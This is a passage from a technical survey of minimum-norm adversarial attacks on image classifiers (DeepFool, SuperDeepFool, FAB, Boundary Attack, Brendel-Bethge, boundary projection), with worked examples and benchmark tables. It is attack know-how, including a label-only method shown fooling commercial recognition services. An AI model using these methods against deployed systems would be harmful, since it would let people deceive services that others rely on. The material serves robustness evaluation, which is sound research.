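DeepFool then recomputes all the scores and gradients at the new point and repeats the step until the label changes. The steps can converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end.

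The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 1 with a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 5 is 0.4 away. For a linear classifier, the inputs with label $y$ form a region with flat faces, and the first step lands on the nearest face, so DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation exactly (apart from the extra 2%). Versions for other norms compute the distances by dividing by the dual norm of the gradient. Under $\ell_\infty$, the step is $\Delta_l/\|w_l\|_1$ times the sign of $w_l$.

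DeepFool is fast because the distance formula sets the length of each step, so there is no step size to tune or constant to search for. With two classes, it is Newton's root-finding method applied to a problem with more unknowns than equations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Each iteration needs gradients for several classes, but when Cinà and colleagues ran the original code on five CIFAR-10 networks, it averaged only 3 to 7 forward passes and 19 to 51 backward passes per image. Carlini-Wagner in its usual configuration makes tens of thousands of each.

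In 2015 the alternatives were L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size along the sign of the gradient. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ perturbation as a fraction of the image's own norm, followed by the time per image:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20; 110 ms | 0.25; over 4 s | 1.0; 20 ms |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11; 50 ms | 0.12; over 2 s | 0.39; 10 ms |
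| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023; 1,100 ms | 0.024; over 50 s | 0.12; 180 ms |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030; 220 ms | 0.039; over 7 s | 0.13; 50 ms |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027; 510 ms | not run | 0.035; 50 ms |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019; 800 ms | not run | 0.047; 80 ms |

DeepFool found perturbations 4% to 23% smaller than those of L-BFGS and ran more than 30 times faster. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less informative because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all images. They chose the smallest step size that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary.

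Smaller perturbations also made better training data. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool's examples lowered test error on all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, while training on fast gradient sign examples raised it on all four, for example from 11.5% to 21.2% on Network in Network. Training on DeepFool's examples also increased measured robustness by about 50% on MNIST, but this was measured with DeepFool itself, which may overstate the gain for a network trained against it.

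### A worked example

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy and say that it may miss the smallest perturbation. A curved boundary in two dimensions shows how this happens. Take two input values $u$ and $v$, ignore the limits on pixel values, and let the margin be

$$m(u,v) = 4 - u^2 - v.$$

The model is right below the parabola $v = 4 - u^2$ and wrong above it. The attack starts at $(0.5, 0)$.

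**The DeepFool step.** At the start, the margin is $4 - 0.25 - 0 = 3.75$. Its gradient is $(-2u, -1) = (-1, -1)$, with squared length 2. The step leads to

$$(0.5,\ 0) + \tfrac{3.75}{2}\,(1,\ 1) = (2.375,\ 1.875),$$

at a distance of $1.875\sqrt{2} \approx 2.65$. The linear approximation predicts a margin of zero there, but the true margin is $4 - 5.64 - 1.875 \approx -3.52$. The point is misclassified, so DeepFool stops, far beyond the boundary. (The extra 2% would take it to 2.70.)

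**A line search back.** The points between the start and the DeepFool point have the form $(0.5 + s,\ s)$. Setting the margin to zero gives

$$4 - (0.5+s)^2 - s = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^2 + 2s - 3.75 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = -1 + \sqrt{4.75} \approx 1.179.$$

The boundary point is $(1.679, 1.179)$, and its distance is $1.179\sqrt{2} \approx 1.67$.

**One projection onto the normal.** The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary. At this point it is $n = (2u, 1) = (3.359, 1)$, with length 3.505. The perturbation so far is $r = (1.179, 1.179)$. Keeping only the part of $r$ that lies along $n$ leaves a perturbation of length

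$$\frac{r \cdot n}{\|n\|_2} = \frac{3.962 + 1.179}{3.505} \approx 1.47.$$

It leads to $(1.906, 0.419)$, where the margin is about $-0.05$, so the model still gets this point wrong.

The boundary point closest to the start minimizes the squared distance $(u-0.5)^2 + (4-u^2)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2u^3 - 7u - 0.5 = 0$. The relevant root is $u \approx 1.906$, which gives $v \approx 0.369$ and a minimum distance of 1.45.

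| Stage | Point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (2.375, 1.875) | 2.65 |
| Line search | (1.679, 1.179) | 1.67 |
| Projection | (1.906, 0.419) | 1.47 |
| True minimum | (1.906, 0.369) | 1.45 |

DeepFool went too far here and in the wrong direction, and the line search corrects only the distance. The gradient at the start points along $(1, 1)$, but where that line meets the boundary, the normal is 28 degrees away. When DeepFool takes several steps, the direction can drift further, because each step goes to the boundary nearest the current point, regardless of where the original image was.

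Both errors occur in real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (*SuperDeepFool*, 2023) scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most still fooled the network until shrunk to about 90% of their length, whereas a minimal perturbation should fail if shrunk at all. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal to the boundary, which is 1 when the two are parallel. It was 0.89 on a small network but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two modern ones, where the perturbations were closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it.

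### Why parallel is not enough

At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation must be parallel to the boundary's normal. Otherwise, moving the point slightly along the boundary would bring it closer to the original image. This argument assumes that the boundary is smooth and that no pixel is at the limit of its allowed range. A ReLU network's boundary has no single normal where two flat pieces meet, and the nearest point can be at such a corner.

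Even on a smooth boundary, a parallel perturbation need not be the smallest. The cubic equation in the example has three roots, and at each of them the perturbation is parallel to the normal:

- $(1.906, 0.369)$ is the true minimum, at distance 1.45.
- $(-1.834, 0.636)$ lies on the other arm of the parabola, at distance 2.42. All its neighbours on the boundary are farther away, so it is a local minimum.
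- $(-0.07, 3.99)$ is near the top of the parabola, at distance 4.04. Its neighbours on both sides are closer.

An attack that looks only for parallel perturbations can stop at any of the three, depending on where it first meets the boundary.

### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool adds the projection from the worked example to DeepFool. The projection replaces a perturbation $r$ with the part of it that lies along the normal $n$ at the point $x + r$:

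$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot n}{\|n\|_2^2}\, n.$$

The new perturbation's length is the old one's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Repeated on its own, the projection either converges to a perturbation parallel to the normal or shrinks $r$ to zero, because it does nothing to keep the point near the boundary. DeepFool steps lead to the boundary, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues alternate them with projections. They prove that each operation converges on its own under certain conditions, but they don't prove that the combination does.

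They tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone had a median perturbation of 0.15 and used 14 gradients per image. One DeepFool step followed by one projection gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and three steps per projection gave 0.11 with 30. The standard version became the one that runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects once, which gave 0.10 with 32 gradients. Following a single DeepFool step with three projections was worse than following it with one (0.14 against 0.13), perhaps because the extra projections undo the progress towards the boundary.

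If the projected point is still misclassified, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, DeepFool resumes from that point. The outcome depends on how the boundary curves. In the parabola example, the region of correctly classified inputs bulges outwards, so the projected point lands outside it and one round is enough. If the boundary curved the other way, the projected point could be correctly classified, and another round would follow.

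SuperDeepFool projects from the DeepFool point and does the line search last. In the example, the normal at $(2.375, 1.875)$ is $(4.75, 1)$, and the projection shortens the perturbation from 2.65 to 2.22. The line search then reduces it to 1.455, compared with 1.47 for the opposite order and a true minimum of 1.453.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to plain DeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks, which cut the perturbations by 15% to 19%. On the network with ordinary training, the line search reduced DeepFool's median perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16, and SuperDeepFool with a line search reached 0.09, so most of the improvement came from SuperDeepFool's better direction. On one adversarially trained network, the corresponding medians were 1.36, 1.13 and 1.04, and the line search accounted for most of the improvement. A line search needs only a few forward passes, so it is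 worth adding when using DeepFool for a quick estimate.

The main comparisons are below. Each cell gives the median $\ell_2$ perturbation and the number of gradient computations per image:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | FAB | ALMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 5.31; 43 | 1.37; 52 | 3.34; 10,000 | 1.26; 1,000 | fails on 95% of images |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26; 14 | 0.09; 25 | 0.11; 100 | 0.10; 100 | 0.12; 90,000 |
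| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | not given | 0.65; 46 | 0.77; 210 | 0.68; 100 | not given |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31; 23 | 0.09; 37 | 0.10; 900 | 0.10; 100 | 0.21; 82,667 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36; 34 | 0.80; 49 | 0.81; 900 | 0.85; 100 | 1.17; 52,000 |

SuperDeepFool uses 9 to 15 more gradients per image than DeepFool and finds perturbations that are 41% to 74% smaller. Its perturbations are only slightly smaller than ALMA's, and larger on CROWN-IBP, but it needs between a twentieth and a half as many gradients as ALMA.

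The paper gives DeepFool's median on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design as 0.26 in one place and 0.19 in another. It also appears to count FAB's gradients inconsistently, with ten per iteration on MNIST and one per iteration on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Running times don't depend on how gradients are counted. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, ALMA 1.71, FAB 2.33 and Carlini-Wagner 735. On an adversarially trained network, they took 2.93, 13.10, 16.21 and 5,402 seconds, respectively. SuperDeepFool also had the smallest median on both networks.

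A simple change to the projection adapts the attack to $\ell_\infty$. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this version found perturbations with a median size of 0.019 using 33 gradients, compared with 0.025 for FAB and 0.031 for DeepFool. A targeted version did less well, reaching the chosen label on 98.2% of images.

SuperDeepFool takes so little compute that it can also filter images for AutoAttack. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran it before the four standard attacks, the sequence ran up to twice as fast, and adding an attack cannot raise the estimate of robust accuracy. They also tried replacing the AutoAttack component that takes the most compute with SuperDeepFool, which reduced the number of gradient computations by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9 on six robust networks. On one of these networks, however, the estimate rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the modified sequence missed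 some adversarial examples that the original had found.

### FAB: keeping the original image in view

DeepFool stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced FAB, which uses the same linear approximation but continues after its first success and takes the original image into account at every step. FAB works under the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

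At the current point $x_i$, FAB linearises the boundary with each class and selects the nearest one, as DeepFool does. This gives a flat surface, a hyperplane. FAB then finds the point of the hyperplane closest to $x_i$ and the point closest to the original image $x$. If $P$ stands for this projection, the basic step is a weighted average of the two:

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

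where $d_i$ and $d_0$ are the distances from $x_i$ and $x$ to the hyperplane. With $\alpha = 0$ the step would be much like DeepFool's. A positive $\alpha$ pulls the search towards the part of the hyperplane nearest the original image. Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the hyperplane is a good approximation only near $x_i$, and $P(x)$ may be a long way off.

FAB's projection respects the limits on pixel values, whereas DeepFool's ignores them and clips the result afterwards. In the earlier linear example, with a margin of 2 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, suppose again that the second value starts at 0.3. The unrestricted $\ell_2$ solution is $(-0.24, -0.32)$, but the second value can fall by only 0.3. Clipping gives $(-0.24, -0.3)$, which leaves a margin of 0.08, so the model still classifies the input correctly. FAB's projection lowers the first value by 0.267 instead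 and reaches the boundary. Computing this projection exactly takes little more work than sorting the pixels. If the hyperplane doesn't pass through the box of valid images, FAB goes to the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane.

FAB also overshoots on purpose, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to make crossing the boundary more likely. If the new point is misclassified, FAB saves it if it is the closest so far and then takes a backward step, moving 10% of the way back to the original image:

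$$x_{i+1} \leftarrow 0.1\,x + 0.9\,x_{i+1}.$$

The next iteration starts from there. The search crosses the boundary again and again, usually a little closer to the image each time.

On the parabola, FAB's first step is DeepFool's step plus 5%, which ends at distance 2.78. The backward step reduces this to 2.51. The point is still on the wrong side of the boundary, so the new hyperplane lies between it and the start, and the projection moves it back towards the boundary. The second iteration ends at 1.90 and the third at 1.75. In the second iteration, the projection of the original point alone would have been at distance 1.48, but the cap gives it a weight of only 0.1. The cap adds iterations in this example, but it can prevent a bad jump on a less regular boundary.

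After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to search along the line from the best example to the original image. It can also restart from random points half as far from the original image as the best example from earlier runs.

Croce and Hein tested these additions separately on an adversarially trained MNIST network under $\ell_\infty$. Adding the pull towards the original image alone improved on DeepFool, and adding the backward step and the restarts improved the results further. The pull still helped when the attack included the backward step.

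### No step size, and no dependence on scale

As in DeepFool, the distance to the hyperplane determines how far FAB moves. PGD does not set its step size this way, so Croce and Hein tried six step sizes for each norm to find a good one. FAB has other parameters, but the same values worked for all three norms on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet needed different values.

FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by 100 multiplies both the gap and the gradient by 100, so the hyperplane stays the same. Scale does affect PGD with cross-entropy loss, because very large scores make its gradient vanish, as happened with defensive distillation.

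The scale of a network's scores can greatly affect PGD's estimate of robust accuracy. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, PGD estimated 90.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255. After Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, which changes none of the network's decisions, the estimate fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB found a robust accuracy of 0.3% on the original network without any adjustment.

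FAB needs more computation per iteration. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass has to produce a gradient for every class. They say that the projections take little time by comparison, except on shallow networks, although Pintor and colleagues' timings suggest a larger overhead. With 1,000 classes, the standard version becomes slow and needs a lot of memory. A targeted version considers one likely wrong class at a time, so the computation and memory it needs do not grow with the number of classes. AutoAttack includes FAB as one of its four attacks.

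### What FAB gained

The average $\ell_2$ perturbations in Croce and Hein's tests were:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
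| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

FAB's perturbations are 12% smaller than DeepFool's on the ordinary MNIST network, 77% smaller on the one with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, and 23% to 28% smaller on the other four. Under $\ell_\infty$, they are 15% to 36% smaller. FAB's advantage over Carlini-Wagner is slight except on the MNIST network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training.

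That network's estimated robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. For perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 2, the estimate was 91.6% with DeepFool, 64.4% with Carlini-Wagner and 57.8% with PGD using 100 restarts. FAB lowered it to 15.6% with a single run and 0.2% with 100 restarts.

For 1,000 images, FAB with 10 restarts took 161 seconds on MNIST and 1,209 on CIFAR-10, while Carlini-Wagner took 944 and 3,691. With 100 restarts, FAB took ten times as long and was slower than Carlini-Wagner. PGD with 100 restarts took 3,825 and 31,900 seconds to estimate robust accuracy at five perturbation sizes. FAB gets all five estimates from one run. Croce and Hein give no times for DeepFool but describe it as much faster than the rest.

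PGD did better than FAB on Restricted ImageNet under two of the three norms. Averaged over three networks and five perturbation sizes, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than FAB's under $\ell_\infty$ and 1.5 points lower under $\ell_2$, but 2.5 points higher under $\ell_1$.

### An independent comparison

Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack at most 2,000 passes per image and compared its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks together could produce. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a smaller perturbation for any image. The table gives the scores under $\ell_2$ for the original implementations of DeepFool and FAB, with their average number of backward passes:

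| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | FAB | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.2%; 24 | 96.8%; 1,544 | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 58.0%; 51 | 84.1%; 635 | 88.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1%; 24 | 96.8%; 1,465 | 98.0% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 1.2%; 20 | 1.4%; 453 | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50.0%; 19 | 93.6%; 1,506 | 98.4% |

DeepFool scores low because it stops after so few passes, but more computation doesn't necessarily help. The DeepFool implementation in ART, a popular library, made more than 1,600 backward passes on four of these networks and scored lower than the original on all four. FAB came within five points of the best attack on every network except the one with gradient obfuscation.

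On that network, both attacks fooled the model on more than 90% of the images, but the perturbations were so large that the attacks scored almost nothing. The defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's scores jump as the input changes. The gradient at one point is then little guide to where the boundary is, and an attack that uses that gradient to set its step length can land far from the boundary. Croce and Hein describe FAB as robust to gradient masking, meaning defences that hide useful gradients. Their evidence supports this for badly scaled scores, but not for scores that jump.

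The comparison does not include SuperDeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that masked gradients can mislead it too. Since it takes the same steps as DeepFool, it would probably do poorly on the same network.

Newer evaluations use the idea behind these three attacks more than the attacks themselves. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks that includes none of the three, and FAB appears only as part of the AutoAttack baseline. But their minimum-norm version of APGD, which is in the pool, sets its initial perturbation size using the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses for its first step.

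## Attacks that start from a misclassified input and walk along the boundary

DeepFool and FAB start at the original image and search for the decision boundary. Other attacks start at an image that the model already misclassifies and follow the boundary towards the original. The starting image may look nothing like the original, because the search only has to stay at or beyond the boundary while reducing the distance to the original. These attacks need an adversarial starting point, so choosing one is part of the method.

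### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is label-only. It uses the class that the model returns for each query, but not gradients or scores. An outsider attacking a commercial image-recognition service may get only the class.

If any wrong label will do, the starting point is random noise. The attack draws every pixel at random and tries again if the model happens to return the original label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the starting point is a photograph of that class. From then on the attack is a random walk. Let $d$ be the current distance to the original image. At each step, the attack

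1. draws Gaussian noise and scales it to a small fraction of $d$;
2. adds it to the current image and projects the result back to distance $d$ from the original, which makes this a sideways step;
3. queries the model, and starts the step again if the label has reverted to the original one;
4. otherwise moves a small fraction of $d$ towards the original, and keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it.

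If the inward moves are 1% of the distance, a hundred successful ones reduce it to 37% of its starting value.

The attack adjusts both step lengths. When a sideways step is short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of random directions should leave the image misclassified. The attack shortens the sideways step if far fewer do and lengthens it if half or more do. It also adjusts the inward step according to how often that step succeeds. Close to a local minimum, only very short inward steps succeed, and the attack has converged when their length falls to zero.

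Brendel and colleagues measured squared error per pixel. Converted to $\ell_2$ length, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation on MNIST was 1.68, against 1.31 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.13, against 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.13 for DeepFool. On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 8% to 33% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's and 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's. DeepFool's advantage over Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet is odd, since Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse by a wide margin. Brendel and colleagues left Carlini-Wagner at its default settings, which probably did not suit these networks. Even so, the Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted labels, and its perturbations were close in size to those of attacks with full access to the network.

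The Boundary Attack needed many more queries than attacks that use gradients. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it made 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini-Wagner made 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool made 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the last small reductions of the perturbation, which becomes hard to see much earlier. In one targeted example that started from a photograph of a Dalmatian, no trace of the dog was visible after about 10,000 queries.

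Defences that hide gradients do not stop the Boundary Attack, because it does not use them. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken, raised the attack's median perturbation from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack to fool two commercial services, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, although most of these perturbations were larger and some left slightly visible noise.

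### The Brendel-Bethge attack

A random walk along the boundary uses most of its queries to estimate the boundary's local orientation. An attack with access to the network's gradients can compute this from a single backward pass. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* introduced the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and follows the boundary as the Boundary Attack does, but uses gradients to compute each step instead of choosing it at random.

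The paper lists three possible starting points: random noise, a real image that the model puts in another class, and the output of another attack. All its experiments use the real image closest to the original in $\ell_2$ among those with a different label (or, in a targeted attack, the target label).

The starting image is usually far beyond the boundary, so the attack runs a binary search of up to ten steps along the line between it and the original image. This locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

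**Local boundary.** At the current point $\tilde{x}$, the attack computes the margin $m(\tilde{x})$ and its gradient $b$, which give a linear approximation of the boundary. DeepFool uses the same approximation, but this attack computes it next to the boundary, where it needs to be accurate.

**Trust-region problem.** The attack then looks for the step $s$ that brings the image closest to the original $x$:

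$$\min_{s}\ \|x - \tilde{x} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^d, \quad b \cdot s = -m(\tilde{x}), \quad \|s\|_2^2 \le r.$$

The first condition keeps the pixels valid. The second puts the new point on the approximate boundary, which also corrects any drift off the true boundary from the last step. (The paper omits the minus sign. Without it, the step would double the drift instead of removing it.) The third limits the length of the step, because the flat approximation holds only near the current point. The region it allows is called the trust region, and its size $r$ is the attack's only important setting. The attack avoids the penalty weight that must be balanced in Carlini-Wagner and the perturbation size that must be fixed in advance in PGD.

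Only the norm in the objective changes between versions of the attack. The step limit is always in $\ell_2$. Take again the linear margin of 2 with gradient $(3, 4)$, ignore the pixel limits, and suppose that the binary search has ended at the perturbation $(-0.6, -0.05)$. This is on the boundary, since $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.05 = 2$. With steps of at most 0.2 ($r = 0.04$), the exact solutions are:

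| Norm | Perturbation after one step | Size before and after | Steps to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | $(-0.67, 0)$ | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | $(-0.44, -0.17)$ | 0.65 to 0.61 | 4 |
| $\ell_2$ | $(-0.44, -0.17)$ | 0.60 to 0.47 | 3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(-0.44, -0.17)$ | 0.60 to 0.44 | 2 |

Under $\ell_0$, the attack removes the small second change and enlarges the first to compensate. Under the other norms, it moves the opposite way along the boundary and stops at $(-2/7, -2/7)$ for $\ell_\infty$, $(-0.24, -0.32)$ for $\ell_2$ and $(0, -0.5)$ for $\ell_1$.

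For an image, the optimization problem has thousands of unknowns. General-purpose solvers can handle the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions, but they are too slow and numerically unstable at this scale. The paper instead derives an iterative algorithm for each norm from the dual problem, an equivalent formulation that is easier to solve. It reports that solving for the step adds little running time compared with PGD.

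On a curved boundary, the attack has to re-estimate the direction after every step. In the worked example for DeepFool, the boundary is a parabola, the original is at $(0.5, 0)$, and the line search reached the boundary at $(1.679, 1.179)$. Starting from that point with $\ell_2$ steps of at most 0.3, the distance to the original falls from 1.67 to 1.55, 1.47 and then 1.454, close to the true minimum of 1.453. But if the walk starts on the other side of the parabola's top, short steps lead down the other arm to a local minimum at distance 2.42, where the attack cannot detect the closer point across the top.

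### Results against PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The paper tests the attack on 1,000 images for each of six networks, five of which have some defence. To make the comparison fair, it runs every attack five times per image and tries many settings for most of the competitors, up to 96 for Carlini-Wagner. The table gives the untargeted results. The $\ell_\infty$ columns show accuracy at one perturbation size per network. The PGD results there come from the better of two versions, the second of which uses the Adam optimiser. The $\ell_2$ columns show median perturbations. In all columns, lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

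| Network | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | Brendel-Bethge, $\ell_\infty$ | Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ | DDN, $\ell_2$ | Brendel-Bethge, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 53.4% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 72.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 31.3% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
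| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Brendel-Bethge does at least as well as its competitors in every row, but its gain is negligible on the CIFAR-10 network and the distilled one. On the two ImageNet networks, it reduces accuracy by 10.8 and 13.2 percentage points more than PGD does, but its $\ell_2$ perturbations are only slightly smaller than Carlini-Wagner's.

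Brendel-Bethge's largest $\ell_2$ gain is on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where Carlini-Wagner's median distance is almost three times as large. FAB, which also stays close to the boundary, reached about the same distance as Brendel-Bethge on a similar network.

The targeted results are similar. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the median perturbation size is 1.70 for Brendel-Bethge and 4.79 for Carlini-Wagner. PGD with Adam does better than Brendel-Bethge in only one targeted comparison, reducing accuracy on the logit-pairing network to 0.6% rather than 0.9%.

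Under $\ell_1$, EAD, a relative of Carlini-Wagner, produces perturbations 1.1 to 5.1 times as large as Brendel-Bethge's in the untargeted tests. Under $\ell_0$, the older Saliency Map attack changes a median of 179 pixels on the adversarially trained MNIST network, while Brendel-Bethge changes 56. On the CIFAR-10 network, the Saliency Map attack changes a median of 107 input values and Brendel-Bethge changes 7. The older $\ell_0$ attacks were weak baselines because they often failed on the defended networks.

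The $\ell_2$ version of the Brendel-Bethge attack comes close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, whereas Carlini-Wagner often needs several hundred iterations. Under $\ell_\infty$, PGD is slightly ahead for roughly the first ten queries, while Brendel-Bethge is still locating the boundary, but PGD falls behind after that.

The Brendel-Bethge attack also needs little tuning. Making the trust region a hundred times larger or smaller than the best value worsens its results by less than 15%, while a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of ten worsens Carlini-Wagner's by almost 50%. Repeating the run matters more than tuning. Brendel-Bethge's results are 4% worse with one setting instead of eight, but 15% to 19% worse with one setting and one run instead of five. The results of PGD and Carlini-Wagner worsen by about as much, so following the boundary does not remove the problem of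 local minima.

### Walking on the edge: a fast first stage and a refinement

Brendel-Bethge takes its starting point from a set of images, whereas boundary projection (BP), introduced by Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) in *Walking on the Edge*, computes one. To avoid the oscillation that slows Carlini-Wagner and DDN, BP first crosses the boundary as quickly as it can and then moves along it. The user fixes $K$, the total number of iterations across both stages.

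Stage 1 starts at the original image and takes long steps in the direction that lowers the probability of the true class:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x_i - \alpha\gamma_i\,\hat{g}\right), \qquad \gamma_i = \gamma_{\min} + \frac{i}{K+1}\left(1-\gamma_{\min}\right).$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the true class, scaled to length 1. Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.7$, so the first step has length 1.4 and later steps are longer. These steps are several times larger than their final perturbations on ImageNet. Stage 1 only has to find a misclassified image, and stage 2 then has to reduce the size of the perturbation.

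Stage 2 splits the perturbation into a part along $\hat{g}$ and a sideways part perpendicular to it. While the image is misclassified, the attack keeps the part along $\hat{g}$ fixed, which keeps the loss roughly constant, and shortens the sideways part until the whole perturbation has shrunk by the factor $\gamma_i$. Suppose the two parts have lengths 1.2 and 0.9, for a total length of 1.5. With $\gamma_i = 0.9$, the target is 1.35, and the sideways part shrinks to 0.62. With $\gamma_i = 0.7$, the target is 1.05, which is less than 1.2, so the attack removes the sideways part and stops at 1.2. If a step takes the image back into the true class, the attack moves it out along $-\hat{g}$ until the perturbation has grown by the factor $1/\gamma_i$. Since $\gamma_i$ rises towards 1, the changes become smaller during the run.

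Brendel-Bethge's second condition returns the image to the boundary at every step, whereas BP keeps the loss at its current value. On a linear model with two classes, stage 1 moves straight along the gradient, so the perturbation has no component perpendicular to it and stage 2 cannot undo the overshoot. BP works on neural networks because their gradients change direction from point to point.

Zhang and colleagues also require a perturbed image to be a valid image file, in which each pixel takes one of 256 values. This requirement matters a great deal when perturbations are tiny. With 20 iterations on ImageNet, rounding the pixels only at the end gave an average perturbation of 1.44, while rounding at every iteration and adjusting each step to allow for it gave 0.35.

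The table gives average $\ell_2$ perturbations after rounding. Success rates below 100% are in brackets, and the averages cover only successful attacks. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | Iterations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ version | 20 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 3.63 (63%) |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ version | 100 | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 × 20 | 1.94 | 0.56 (99%) | 1.70 |
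| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82%) | 0.63 | 1.18 (99%) |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| BP | 20 | 1.45 | 0.49 (97%) | 0.35 |
| BP | 100 | 1.37 | 0.30 (97%) | 0.28 |

On ImageNet, BP finds smaller perturbations in 20 iterations than DDN does in 100. Stage 1 takes 3 of the 20 on average, leaving 17 for refinement. Without rounding, the average perturbation size falls to 0.20 for BP after 20 iterations and 0.28 for DDN after 100, so BP's lead does not depend on how it rounds. On CIFAR-10, DDN is clearly better after 100 iterations, and BP fails on 3% of the images.

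The table is weak evidence of how small a perturbation Carlini-Wagner can find, because the attack normally runs for thousands of iterations and ran for only 100 here. The PGD rows understate how much computation PGD needed, since Zhang and colleagues ran it at several perturbation sizes and kept the smallest one that succeeded for each image.

BP keeps most of its advantage on adversarially trained networks. With 20 iterations on a robust ImageNet network, its average perturbation norm was 0.35, compared with 1.10 for DDN. With 20 iterations on a robust MNIST network, BP fooled the model on all of the images, while DDN fooled it on only 43%. The two attacks performed about equally on a robust CIFAR-10 network.

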